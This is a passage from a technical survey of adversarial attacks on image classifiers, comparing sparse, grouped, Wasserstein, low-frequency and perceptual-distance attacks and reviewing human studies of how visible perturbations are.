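On the second network, changing the white-box solver while keeping the same distortion set lowers accuracy from 42.7 to 9.1 per cent. On the last network, even Sparse-PGD missed many perturbations that random search found. Zhong and Liu attribute this to the non-convex set, because projecting onto it can move the attack in a very different direction from the gradient. The network had also trained against Sparse-PGD, so it may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

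Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with the same family of attacks, but they counted changed colour values instead of whole pixels. Changing 20 pixels can change up to 60 colour values, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. With 24 colour values and 1,000 iterations, σ-zero fooled Carmon2019 on 77.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66.4 per cent for Sparse-PGD, 72.5 per cent for random search and 38.2 per cent for PGD$_0$. It had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons of this kind. On an undefended ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the median image needed changes to five colour values. They also cite a benchmark of more than 100 gradient attacks, whose first author is also Cinà, in which σ-zero came close to the combined result of all the attacks tested.

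Even for a single method, the result depends on whether the attack counts colour values or pixels. ATOS, the October 2025 attack by Heshmati and colleagues, has a version for each. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the colour-value version changed 14 values in 10 pixels, and the pixel version changed 18 values in 6 pixels. In their untargeted tests on a vision transformer, the pixel version changed 211 pixels, while PGD$_0$ succeeded on every image with 170, although Heshmati and colleagues say that the pixel version almost always changed the fewest.

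These attacks let each pixel change by any amount, so the few changed pixels can stand out. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (Zhu, Chen and Wang, 2021) limits every change to 0.05. With this limit, its targeted attacks needed to change 165 colour values on CIFAR-10 and 2,706 on ImageNet, compared with 289 and 10,837 for GreedyFool. The average change on CIFAR-10 was 0.048, nearly the maximum. This fits the exposed-face condition, because once the attack has selected the values to change, the remaining problem is an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attack on them.

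### From single pixels to blocks

Sparse-PGD can also use its mask to select whole patches, and it may then change every pixel inside them. The network trained with Sparse-PGD kept 46.7 per cent accuracy against the combined attack when the attack could change two 3-by-3 patches.

The 46.7 per cent accuracy against two such patches is also an upper bound on the true accuracy against 20 free pixels, because the patches cover at most 18 pixels. The 61.7 per cent in the table for 20 free pixels is therefore too high by at least 15 points. The gap is even larger on ImageNet-100, where a network trained in the same way kept 61.2 per cent accuracy against 200 free pixels but only 10.0 per cent against two 10-by-10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. The patch attack was presumably stronger because it had far fewer combinations of pixels to search.

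StrAttack, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced, encourages blocks without fixing their number. A square window slides over the image and defines the groups, which overlap if the window moves by less than its own width. The attack minimises

$$f(x+\delta) + \gamma\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \tau \sum_g \|\delta_g\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n ,$$

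where $f$ is low when the network predicts the target class, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are weights.

No simple step handles all these terms at once. Xu and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which gives each term its own copy of the perturbation. One copy shrinks towards zero to keep the $\ell_2$ norm small, and another clips its entries to the permitted range. A third handles the groups by replacing each block $c_g$ with

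$$\max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{\tau}{\rho\,\|c_g\|_2}\Big)\, c_g ,$$

where $\rho$ controls how strongly the copies attract one another. If $\tau/\rho$ is 0.2, a block of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 and a block of length 0.15 disappears. A fourth copy takes a gradient step on $f$ and moves towards the others. Running totals of the disagreements then push the copies together over the iterations.

In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed 487 of 3,072 values on average, while Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 2,956. Both attacks always succeeded, and their mean $\ell_2$ norms were almost equal, at 0.353 and 0.347. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed a fifth as many values as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its $\ell_2$ norm was higher, at 1.06 compared with 0.68. Perturbations were less sparse with overlapping groups, which changed 562 values on CIFAR-10, than with separate ones.

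Xu and colleagues also truncated Carlini and Wagner's perturbations to match the sparsity of their own, and only 6.7 per cent still worked. This low rate overstates how much those attacks depend on their many small changes, because they did not re-optimise the remaining values.

### Hard constraints and tuned penalties

The max-loss form sets a hard limit on the perturbation's size, so experiments measure how often the attack succeeds. Other attacks, such as Szegedy and colleagues', penalise the size with a weight $\lambda$, which the attacker usually lowers until the attack succeeds. The success rate then tends towards 100 per cent, so the informative result is the perturbation's size. StrAttack combines both approaches, with a hard limit on each value and penalties on the $\ell_2$ norm and the groups.

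For convex problems, varying $\lambda$ gives the solutions for all radii. With an $\ell_0$ penalty, there may be solutions that no $\lambda$ produces. Suppose the lowest values of $f$ attainable with zero, one and two changed pixels are 4, 3 and 0. The penalised totals are then $4$, $3+\lambda$ and $2\lambda$. Changing one pixel gives a lower total than changing none only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and a lower total than changing two only if $\lambda$ is above 3. No $\lambda$ therefore produces the one-pixel solution, and the number of changed pixels jumps from zero to two as $\lambda$ falls past 2.

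Zhu and colleagues encountered such jumps in their homotopy attack, which starts with a weight so large that nothing changes and then lowers it in stages, each starting from the previous perturbation. Because a small reduction in the weight could suddenly add many pixels, they capped the number of new values per stage. If the attack stalled with many small changes, they optimised only the selected values for a while. Without these two additions, the attack on ImageNet changed 16,343 values instead of 2,889.

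The gradual schedule also saves reruns with different weights. On CIFAR-10 an attack took 23 seconds, compared with 143 for StrAttack and 100 for SAPF, an attack that factorises the perturbation into magnitudes and an on-off choice for each value. (Heshmati and colleagues attribute this factorisation to the homotopy attack, which does not use it.)

A version of the attack that perturbs blocks selected an average of 5.5 of 80 blocks on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 of 423 on ImageNet. Grouping roughly tripled the number of changed values, to 502 on CIFAR-10 and 7,711 on ImageNet.

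### Why overlapping windows favour contiguous regions

ATOS replaces the sum of block lengths with a smoothed count of the blocks that contain any change. For windows $g$ that slide over the image, its overlapping smoothed $\ell_0$ penalty is

$$R_\sigma(\delta) = \sum_g \left(1 - \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\delta_g\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\right).$$

When $\sigma$ is small, a window counts as nearly 1 if any of its pixels has changed noticeably, and as 0 if none has.

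In a row of eight pixels with two-pixel windows that move one pixel at a time, changing pixels 4 and 5 affects three windows: (3,4), (4,5) and (5,6). Changing pixels 3 and 6 affects four: (2,3), (3,4), (5,6) and (6,7). The adjacent pair has a smaller penalty because its pixels share a window. In general, away from the ends of the row, $m$ adjacent pixels affect $m+w-1$ windows of width $w$, while $m$ widely separated pixels affect $mw$. With fixed, non-overlapping two-pixel blocks, pixels 3 and 4 would share a block but 4 and 5 would not, so the reduction would depend on where the block boundaries fell.

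The parameter $\sigma$ determines how strongly the penalty favors adjacent changes over separated ones. If each of the two pixels changes by 0.3, the penalty at $\sigma = 0.1$ is 2.98 for the adjacent pair and 3.96 for the separated pair. At $\sigma = 1$, the values are 0.174 and 0.176, and the penalty acts almost like a squared $\ell_2$ norm. Heshmati and colleagues start with a large $\sigma$, for which the penalty is convex, and usually halve it every 200 iterations.

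The penalty is also lower near the edges of the image. On CIFAR-10, ATOS uses 4-by-4 windows that move one pixel at a time. Without padding, a corner pixel belongs to only one window, while a pixel in the middle of the image belongs to 16. The penalty for changing a single corner pixel is therefore a sixteenth of the penalty for making the same change in the middle.

### Success rates and block counts

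Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with FWnucl and GSE. GSE is a group attack by Sadiku and colleagues that combines a non-convex penalty with accelerated gradient steps. The table shows the results for untargeted attacks. In the table, a block is any 8-by-8 window with at least one changed pixel.

| Network | Attack | Success (%) | Pixels changed | Blocks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | FWnucl | 78.9 | 139 | 404 |
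| | GSE | 98.6 | 29 | 150 |
| | ATOS | 100 | 15 | 146 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | FWnucl | 65.5 | 17,663 | 19,647 |
| | GSE | 98.4 | 558 | 1,392 |
| | ATOS | 100 | 666 | 998 |

On ResNet-152, ATOS changed more pixels than GSE but affected fewer blocks. When the target was the class the network ranked least likely, ATOS changed fewer pixels (1,957 compared with 2,953) and affected fewer blocks (2,261 compared with 5,830). FWnucl's high counts are unsurprising, since its distortion set does not limit the number of pixels changed. For the vision transformer, the pixel and block counts in the ATOS rows are identical (860 and 860, 2,644 and 2,644). These are probably copying errors, because changing a single pixel that is not near the image's edges already affects 64 blocks.

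ATOS achieves a success rate of 100 per cent partly because, when it fails on an image, it raises the weight on the classification loss and starts again. Heshmati and colleagues also relaxed the settings of the other attacks, but GSE and FWnucl still failed on some images.

In a second comparison on the CIFAR-10 network, all the attacks also kept individual changes small. ATOS changed 101 pixels and StrAttack 170, and both succeeded on every image, while the homotopy attack succeeded on only 63 per cent. Zhu and colleagues had reported complete success for their homotopy attack, but on another network and with a looser limit. In the new tests, the largest change averaged 0.029 for the homotopy attack and 0.053 for StrAttack, so unequal limits may explain much of the difference in success rates.

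ATOS changed more pixels when its penalty favoured contiguous changes. On the CIFAR-10 network, it changed 6 pixels when it penalised single pixels and 15 when it penalised windows. On ResNet-152, it changed 98 and 666 pixels, respectively.

### Do grouped perturbations explain the classifier?

Xu and colleagues argue that StrAttack reveals which parts of an image matter to the classifier. In one of their examples, an attack that turns an ostrich into a unicycle concentrates on a region shaped like the unicycle's frame. They measured the effect with an interpretability score,

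$$\mathrm{IS}(\delta) = \frac{\|B \circ \delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} ,$$

where $B$ is 1 on pixels that a separate map marks as important and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. With class activation maps on 500 ImageNet examples, StrAttack scored 0.77 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 0.65. In terms of squared length, about 59 and 42 per cent of the perturbation fell on the marked regions.

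The difference is real but hard to interpret. Class activation maps usually highlight a few connected regions, and the group penalty favours connected perturbations, so the two are more likely to overlap. A fairer baseline would be a contiguous perturbation of similar size, placed without using the map. Xu and colleagues also used saliency maps, where StrAttack's lead was small. Those maps rank pixels by how much changing them would help the attack, so any efficient attack should score well.

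In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the pixel attack sometimes changed pixels outside the object because these did more to fool the network, while the group attack generally covered the object. Both attacked the same kind of network, so the penalty partly determined where the changes fell. If isolated background pixels can change the prediction, a map made with the group penalty leaves out something the classifier responds to.

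A successful attack on a region also does not show that the classifier relied on that region to classify the original image. Zhong and Liu chose a mask in the shape of a letter "A" and confined an attack to it, with changes of at most 8/255. The attack cut an undefended network's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 83.0 to 2.0 per cent. This shows that changes within the mask are sufficient to alter the prediction, but not that the network recognises animals by looking for the letter A.

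Structure in a perturbation is better evidence about the model when the penalty does not impose it. Heshmati and colleagues found that even their pixel-wise perturbations of a vision transformer followed its patch grid. Kuvshinova and colleagues' universal perturbations did too, so two different attacks point to the same property of the architecture.

Heshmati and colleagues make a stronger claim for ATOS on adversarially trained networks, where the altered regions can resemble features of the new class. They call the results counterfactual explanations, meaning small changes that show what would have led to a different prediction. In their examples, FWnucl's perturbations for the same networks looked like noise, so the choice of attack matters. But the paper shows only two images, and adversarial training is known to make perturbations more meaningful to people. On ordinary networks, ATOS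 perturbations fell only partly on the object, which they take as a sign that the networks lack interpretability. If perturbations on the object are credited to the method and those off it are blamed on the network, the location of a perturbation cannot test whether the explanation is correct.

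## Attack experiments with transport, frequency and perceptual distances

The norms behind low-rank, sparse and grouped attacks measure only the perturbation, so their balls have the same shape around every image. Transport and perceptual distances compare two images, so the shape of the allowed set depends on the original image. A frequency restriction confines the perturbation to certain patterns, such as smooth ones, but the attack still needs a norm to limit the perturbation's size.

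### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats an image as a distribution of mass, with each pixel's brightness as its mass. The distance between two images of equal total brightness is the least work it takes to rearrange one into the other. If $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost per unit, usually the distance in pixels, then

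$$W(x,x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i , \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = x'_j .$$

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed Wasserstein balls as distortion sets. The radius is relative to the image's total brightness, so a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10 per cent of the brightness by one pixel, or 5 per cent by two. In colour images, brightness can move only within its own channel.

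Suppose a row of three pixels has values $x = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$. Moving 0.2 from the first pixel to the second gives $(0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$, and moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the third gives $(0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.3)$. Both results are at a transport distance of 0.2 from $x$. Their $\ell_1$ distances from $x$ are 0.4 and 0.2, because $\ell_1$ depends only on how much each pixel changes, not on how far the mass moves. An $\ell_1$ ball of radius 0.3 around $x$ would therefore exclude the first result and include the second.

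Suppose the gradient is $(1, 4, 6)$ and the transport radius is 0.2. The move to the neighbour gains $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ and the longer move gains $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the move to the neighbour is better. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2, the attacker would brighten the third pixel and gain 1.2. That perturbation lies outside every transport ball because it adds brightness to the image.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, derived the linear oracle for this set, leaving out the box constraint. It puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of transport cost. Each pixel $i$ sends its mass to the pixel $j$ with the largest value of

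$$G_j - \lambda\, C_{ij} ,$$

and the attacker adjusts $\lambda$ until the plan fits the budget. In the example the right price is 3. There is always a best plan in which at most one pixel splits its mass, while every other pixel moves all of its mass or none. With a small budget, the best step therefore changes few pixels.

The transport ball is convex, so the exposed-face condition still applies. But the ball is not symmetric, because a black pixel can receive mass but cannot lose any, so the dual norm does not apply. The best possible gain therefore depends on the image as well as the gradient.

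### How an approximate projection weakened the first attack

An exact projection onto the transport ball involves a plan with $n^2$ entries. Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding an entropy term that favours plans which spread mass evenly. They could then solve it with a variant of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix. They also let mass move only within a 5-by-5 window. Their attack, projected Sinkhorn, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7 to 3 per cent at a radius of 0.1.

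The smoothed projection returns an allowed image, but often one well inside the ball. Wu and colleagues measured this with two random 400-pixel images at a distance of 0.797. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should give a distance of 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn gave 0.437 with the least smoothing that ran without numerical errors. When the ball had radius 1, the image was already inside and should not have moved, but its distance fell to 0.555. In an attack with small steps, each projection therefore pulls the image back towards the original. Two-stage projection in $\ell_1$ attacks has a similar fault.

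Wu and colleagues instead optimised the transport plan itself. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the projection splits into a separate small problem for each pixel, and about 15 rounds of bisection find the right $\lambda$. Their Frank-Wolfe attack smooths the oracle slightly because $\lambda$ alone does not always determine the plan. In the example, when $\lambda = 3$, leaving the first pixel's mass in place is as good as moving it to the neighbouring pixel.

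The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 residual network with a clean accuracy of 94.76 per cent. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.003 | Radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original smoothing | 93.0 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, less smoothing | 89.9 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| PGD with exact projection | 30.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

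With the exact projection, attacks at a radius of 0.005 did about as much damage as Wong and colleagues had reported at 0.1, a radius 20 times as large. The solver also affected training. At radius 0.005, a network trained on the Frank-Wolfe attack kept 56.8 per cent accuracy against all the attacks, compared with 41.2 per cent for one trained on projected Sinkhorn.

The box constraint is harder to enforce here than in an $\ell_p$ ball. Mass moved to a bright pixel can push it above 1, and clamping then removes mass, which leaves the transport distance undefined. Wu and colleagues therefore finish with a projection that satisfies both constraints. At radius 0.005, this correction raised the accuracy under PGD from 0.2 to 3.4 per cent. They had no such correction for projected Sinkhorn, so the older attack looks stronger in the table than it would with one.

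The correction also failed in one case. On an MNIST network trained with projected Sinkhorn, accuracy under Frank-Wolfe rose from 4.8 per cent at radius 0.1 to 39.6 per cent at radius 0.5, even though true robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius.

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found that the original attack often used less than half its budget. They built the pixel limits into the projection and changed the gradient step, for which Wong and colleagues had used only the signs of the gradient entries. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of about 0.1, the original attack left accuracy at 82 per cent. Larger steps reduced this to 55 per cent, and larger steps along the gradient itself to 20 per cent.

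Hu and colleagues also found a gap in the original definition. It compared images after scaling them to equal total brightness, so a dimmed image was at a distance of zero from the original. Dividing the brightness by 30 made Wong and colleagues' defended MNIST network misclassify 86 per cent of the test images. The corrected set requires the total brightness to stay the same.

### What transport perturbations look like

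Wong and colleagues observed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the picture, whereas $\ell_\infty$ perturbations also changed the background. Wu and colleagues traced these outlines to the entropy term in the solver rather than to the distortion set. Heavy smoothing from this term makes each pixel spread its mass evenly over its neighbours. In a flat region the flows cancel, but at an edge the bright side loses more mass than it gets back, so an outline appears. They reproduced the effect by raising the smoothing in their own Frank-Wolfe attack. With little smoothing, both of their attacks moved only a few pixels, as the linear oracle would suggest.

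The name "Wasserstein attack" is also used for a different problem. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) moves probability mass from data points to altered versions of them, rather than brightness between pixels, under one transport constraint for the whole dataset.

The distortion set for a spatial deformation, such as a rotation or translation, contains every image that the deformation can produce with parameters in a permitted range. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which rotations and translations were sometimes enough to fool a classifier, even though they can be large in $\ell_p$ norm. These sets are generally not convex, because averaging two rotated copies of an image overlays them instead of producing another rotation. The exposed-face condition can still apply to the parameters, such as an angle and two offsets, if their permitted range is convex,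 but it then implies nothing about sparsity or rank in the pixels. A transport ball contains such deformations only if it is large enough. Shifting a digit on a black background by one pixel requires a radius of 1, twice the largest that Wu and colleagues tested on MNIST.

### Restricting an attack to low frequencies

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) represents each colour channel as a sum of cosine waves, from a uniform patch to waves that alternate at almost every pixel. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricts perturbations to the lowest $rd \times rd$ frequencies of each $d$-by-$d$ channel. These perturbations form a linear subspace. For a 224-by-224 colour image and $r = 1/8$, it has 2,352 dimensions out of 150,528.

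A subspace does not limit size, so the distortion set is the part of a norm ball that lies inside it. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the attacker removes the high frequencies from the gradient and rescales what remains. The gradient in the four-pixel example,

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 8 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

has an average of 3.75, so its lowest-frequency part is a uniform patch with that value everywhere. Restricting the attack to uniform patches lowers the gain at radius 1 from 11.18 to 7.5 under an $\ell_2$ limit, and from 21 to 15 under an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

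Restricting the frequencies at a fixed radius only removes perturbations, whereas changing the norm can also add some. The restriction therefore cannot raise the highest loss an ideal attack could reach. The remaining set is still convex, and the exposed-face condition holds if the attacker considers only the permitted frequencies of the gradient. The $\ell_\infty$ prediction that most pixels change by the full amount no longer follows, because few sign patterns are smooth.

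Guo and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack in these subspaces on ImageNet. At $r = 1/8$ it still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, which corresponds to about 1.6 times the $\ell_2$ length. The success rate fell to 95.5 per cent at $r = 1/16$ and 56 per cent at $r = 1/32$. The perturbations became visibly smoother as $r$ fell.

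The modest increase in length suggests that low frequencies matter more than their number would imply. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, confining the attack to a random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions should lengthen the smallest successful perturbation about eightfold. A factor of only 1.6 means that the low-frequency subspace contains about 40 per cent of the squared length of the most efficient direction.

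### Ordinary and defended networks

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether low-frequency attacks benefit from the low frequencies or just from having fewer dimensions to search. It compared four masks that each kept the same number of DCT coefficients: low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The attack was a version of $\ell_\infty$ PGD with momentum, limited to 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every setting on ImageNet, so the smaller search space alone does not explain its success.

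On an ordinary network, the unrestricted attack was stronger than the low-frequency attack. On an adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack did better after a single untargeted step and after ten targeted steps, but not after ten untargeted steps. An ideal attack could not benefit from the restriction, so the restriction probably helped the solver find good perturbations sooner. However, Sharma and colleagues limited the perturbation before applying the mask, and masking can enlarge individual entries, so some final perturbations may have exceeded the nominal radius.

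Low-frequency attacks succeeded about as often on the defended ImageNet networks as on the undefended one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences had mainly reduced vulnerability to high-frequency perturbations. Filters and random transformations placed in front of the adversarially trained network added almost no protection against low-frequency attacks. However, the low-frequency perturbations were visible at 16/255, so part of their success came from a budget too large to keep them hidden.

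The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6 per cent of images at 8/255. Keeping 16-by-16 of the 32-by-32 frequencies lowered this to 46.4 per cent, and keeping 4-by-4 lowered it to 26.5 per cent. Sharma and colleagues attribute the lost advantage to the narrow range of frequencies in such small images. Even so, the 4-by-4 attack retained about half the success rate with less than 2 per cent of the dimensions.

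Recent work also finds that the most harmful frequencies depend on the model. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that middle and high frequencies harm convolutional networks most, while low and middle frequencies harm transformers most. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found PGD at 8/255 effective in both the low and high frequency bands against vision-language models, which process images and text together. The low-frequency version succeeded on 79 per cent of 400 samples.

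*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) argues that low-frequency attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, are inherently inefficient because the gradient that pulls an image towards low frequencies points against the direction of an effective attack. This argument applies to attacks that add a penalty on high frequencies. An attack strictly limited to low frequencies instead discards the high-frequency part of the gradient. The remaining part never points against the full gradient, so the attack becomes less efficient but still makes progress.

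Most of these attacks combine a hand-made mask with an ordinary $\ell_p$ limit. *Frame the adversary* (2026) argues that this limit does not reflect the geometry of the transform, and that the masked perturbation need not solve a well-defined maximisation problem. It instead derives the attack from a constraint on the transformed perturbation. This changes the distortion set, so the linear oracle and the exposed-face condition would have to be restated for the new constraint.

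### Distances between network features

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how differently a pretrained network responds to two images. If $\phi(x)$ lists the normalised outputs of several of its layers, the distance is

$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 .$$

Whether this distance matches human judgement is a separate question from how an attack searches the set.

The set is a ball in the space of features but generally not in the space of pixels. Suppose that $\phi$ has a single feature, the smaller of two pixel values, and that both pixels start at 0. The images $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are then at distance 0 from the original, but their average $(0.5, 0.5)$ is at distance 0.5. If the radius is below 0.5, the set contains the first two images but not their average, so it is not convex. A Frank-Wolfe step could therefore leave the set. There is also no simple formula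 for the projection or the linear oracle.

Part of the convex theory still applies to very small perturbations. The distance is then approximately $\|J\delta\|_2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the features at the original image. If every change in the pixels affects some feature, the perturbations within a given distance form an ellipsoid, and the best step is proportional to $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}G$. For example, suppose the gradient is $(3, 2)$ and the features respond twice as strongly to the first pixel as to the second. The best step is $r\,(0.3,\ 0.8)$. The second pixel changes more, although its gradient is smaller, because the features are less sensitive to it.

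At larger radii, only a local condition remains. If the perturbation uses its full budget and the box constraint is inactive, the gradient of the loss must point in the same direction as the gradient of the distance, provided both gradients exist and the distance gradient is nonzero. This does not imply that the perturbation is sparse, smooth or low-rank. Its pattern depends on both the feature network and the classifier.

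### A general solver for awkward sets

Liang and colleagues built PWCF, the solver from their density measurements, to handle sets like this one. Its optimiser, PyGRANSO, accepts constraints with kinks and reports how well its answer satisfies them. Thousands of separate pixel limits would slow PyGRANSO down, so PWCF combines them into one constraint by requiring the Euclidean length of the vector of violations to be zero. PWCF also runs briefly from ten random starting points and continues from the best.

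One experiment compared PWCF with three earlier LPIPS attacks on the full ImageNet-100 validation set, at a radius of 0.5. PPGD repeatedly linearises the distance and projects back onto the allowed set. LPA replaces the constraint with a penalty, and Fast-LPA is a quicker variant of LPA. An attack counted as successful only if its result both fooled the classifier and satisfied the constraint.

| Attack | Success, margin loss (%) | Violations, margin loss (%) | Success, cross-entropy (%) | Violations, cross-entropy (%) |
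|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCF | 100 | 0 | 93.6 | 0.62 |
| LPA | 97.0 | 0 | 80.5 | 0 |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8 | 41.6 | 3.54 | 73.8 |
| PPGD | 38.5 | 0 | 25.5 | 5.44 |

Success with the margin loss ranged from 38.5 to 100 per cent, although the distortion set was the same throughout. If Liang and colleagues had ignored constraint violations, Fast-LPA could have scored as high as 98.4 per cent. The network misclassified about a quarter of the images without an attack, so if the success rates include those images, PPGD with cross-entropy caused almost no additional misclassifications.

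The radius of 0.5 makes this an easy test for an attack. Liang and colleagues searched for the smallest successful perturbation on 85 of the images, and every radius they found was much smaller than 0.5, so a good solver should succeed every time. The results are therefore better evidence about the solvers than about the robustness of the network. Because the radius is so much larger than an attack needs, how a perturbation looks is also weak evidence about the distortion set.

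Liang and colleagues also tested PWCF on $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_8$ balls, for which standard PGD attacks have no projection formula. Their workshop paper, *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (2022), reports complete success on both, but they had not tried to choose reasonable radii. The $\ell_8$ radius for the defended network was 0.70, enough to change every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by about 40/255.

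The later tests were more demanding. The smallest successful radius in each norm was first estimated on 60 CIFAR-10 images. The estimates were largest for $\ell_{1.5}$, smaller for $\ell_2$ and smallest for $\ell_8$. A working solver must produce this order, because the norms of any single perturbation follow it. The same images were then attacked at 0.8 and 1.2 times the estimated radius. If both searches were perfect, accuracy would be 100 per cent at the smaller radius and 0 at the larger.

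| Norm | Accuracy at 0.8 times the estimate (%) | Accuracy at 1.2 times the estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_{1.5}$ | 98.33 | 13 |
| $\ell_8$ | 93.33 | 1 |

At the smaller radius, the attack still succeeded on one image in $\ell_{1.5}$ and four in $\ell_8$, so the first search had overestimated the radii for those images by at least a quarter. At the larger radius, a successful perturbation was already known for every image, but the max-loss attack failed to find one for 13 per cent of the images in $\ell_{1.5}$. These errors come from the solver and the shape of the loss, since both balls are convex. Both balls also have a closed-form linear oracle, so an attacker could use Frank-Wolfe instead of a general solver.

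## Studies of what people notice

Researchers usually limit a distortion set to changes that a person would consider harmless, and a change can be harmless in three ways. It is invisible if a person comparing the original and altered images cannot tell them apart. It is plausible if a person who sees only the altered image takes it for an ordinary picture, perhaps one with some blur or noise. It preserves the label if the person still names the same object. An invisible change is also plausible and label-preserving, but neither of those two properties guarantees the other. A few extra strokes can turn a handwritten 3 into an ordinary-looking 5, and a lizard with bright red patches may look fake but still be a lizard.

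### The point at which a change becomes visible

Researchers can measure visibility by making observers choose between images. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) sets the threshold at the strength where observers choose correctly 75 per cent of the time, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) let participants strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see it. Thresholds set this way depend partly on how cautious each participant is, but the same participants judged every perturbation.

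Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people online and analysed the 42 who passed all four attention checks. For each of three photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat), participants adjusted ten perturbations until each was just noticeable. Eight perturbations were artificial patterns, such as scattered dots or a box in the centre, and two came from FGSM and PGD. If a distance matched perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would be equally far from the original. The table gives median distances for pixel values between 0 and 255.

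| Distance | Photograph | Smaller distance at the threshold | Larger distance at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Panda | 8,928 (96 scattered pixels) | 1,068,581 (FGSM) |
| $\ell_2$ | Macaw | 1,049 (PGD) | 4,402 (every pixel) |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Cat | 12 (101-by-101 box) | 35 (8-by-12 box) |

Another comparison rules out every $\ell_p$ norm as a measure of what people notice. Changing 288 red values by the same amount gives the same $\ell_p$ norm, for any $p$, wherever those values are in the image. On the cat, participants noticed the change at a median of 37 brightness levels when it was around the eyes and 62 when it was scattered over the picture. On the panda, they noticed a change to a central box at 6 levels and a change to the whole image at 9.5. The box was probably easier to notice because it had a visible border.

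Sen and colleagues did not test nuclear or group norms, but their result for the cat is some evidence against both as measures of what people notice. At equal strength, scattered dots have a larger nuclear norm than a compact patch because it takes more patterns to describe them, and a larger group norm because they fall in more blocks. The change around the cat's eyes is therefore smaller than the scattered dots under both norms, yet people noticed it sooner. Eyes attract attention, though, so the compact shape may not be the reason.

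The earth mover's distance, SSIM and a distance between network features also failed. The formula used for the earth mover's distance compares one-dimensional distributions, so the study did not test the version that Wong and colleagues use, which measures the movement of brightness across the pixel grid. The feature result is also limited because the features came from Inception v3. The FGSM and PGD perturbations attacked that network, so they naturally changed its features a lot. The $\ell_3$ norm varied least across the just-noticeable images, but that ranking depends on how Sen and colleagues scaled the distances to compare them.

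### Visibility at a fixed radius

More recent studies show that perturbations at common $\ell_\infty$ radii are often visible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people using bird photographs, each shown in its original form and attacked at four radii. Participants spotted most of the attacked images at 4/255, the usual ImageNet radius, and more than 80 per cent at 8/255. The task was probably easier because they knew what to look for and saw several versions of each photograph.

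Visibility depends on more than the radius. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed faces side by side. They did no better than chance at a radius of 4/255 and were right 60.8 per cent of the time at 8/255.

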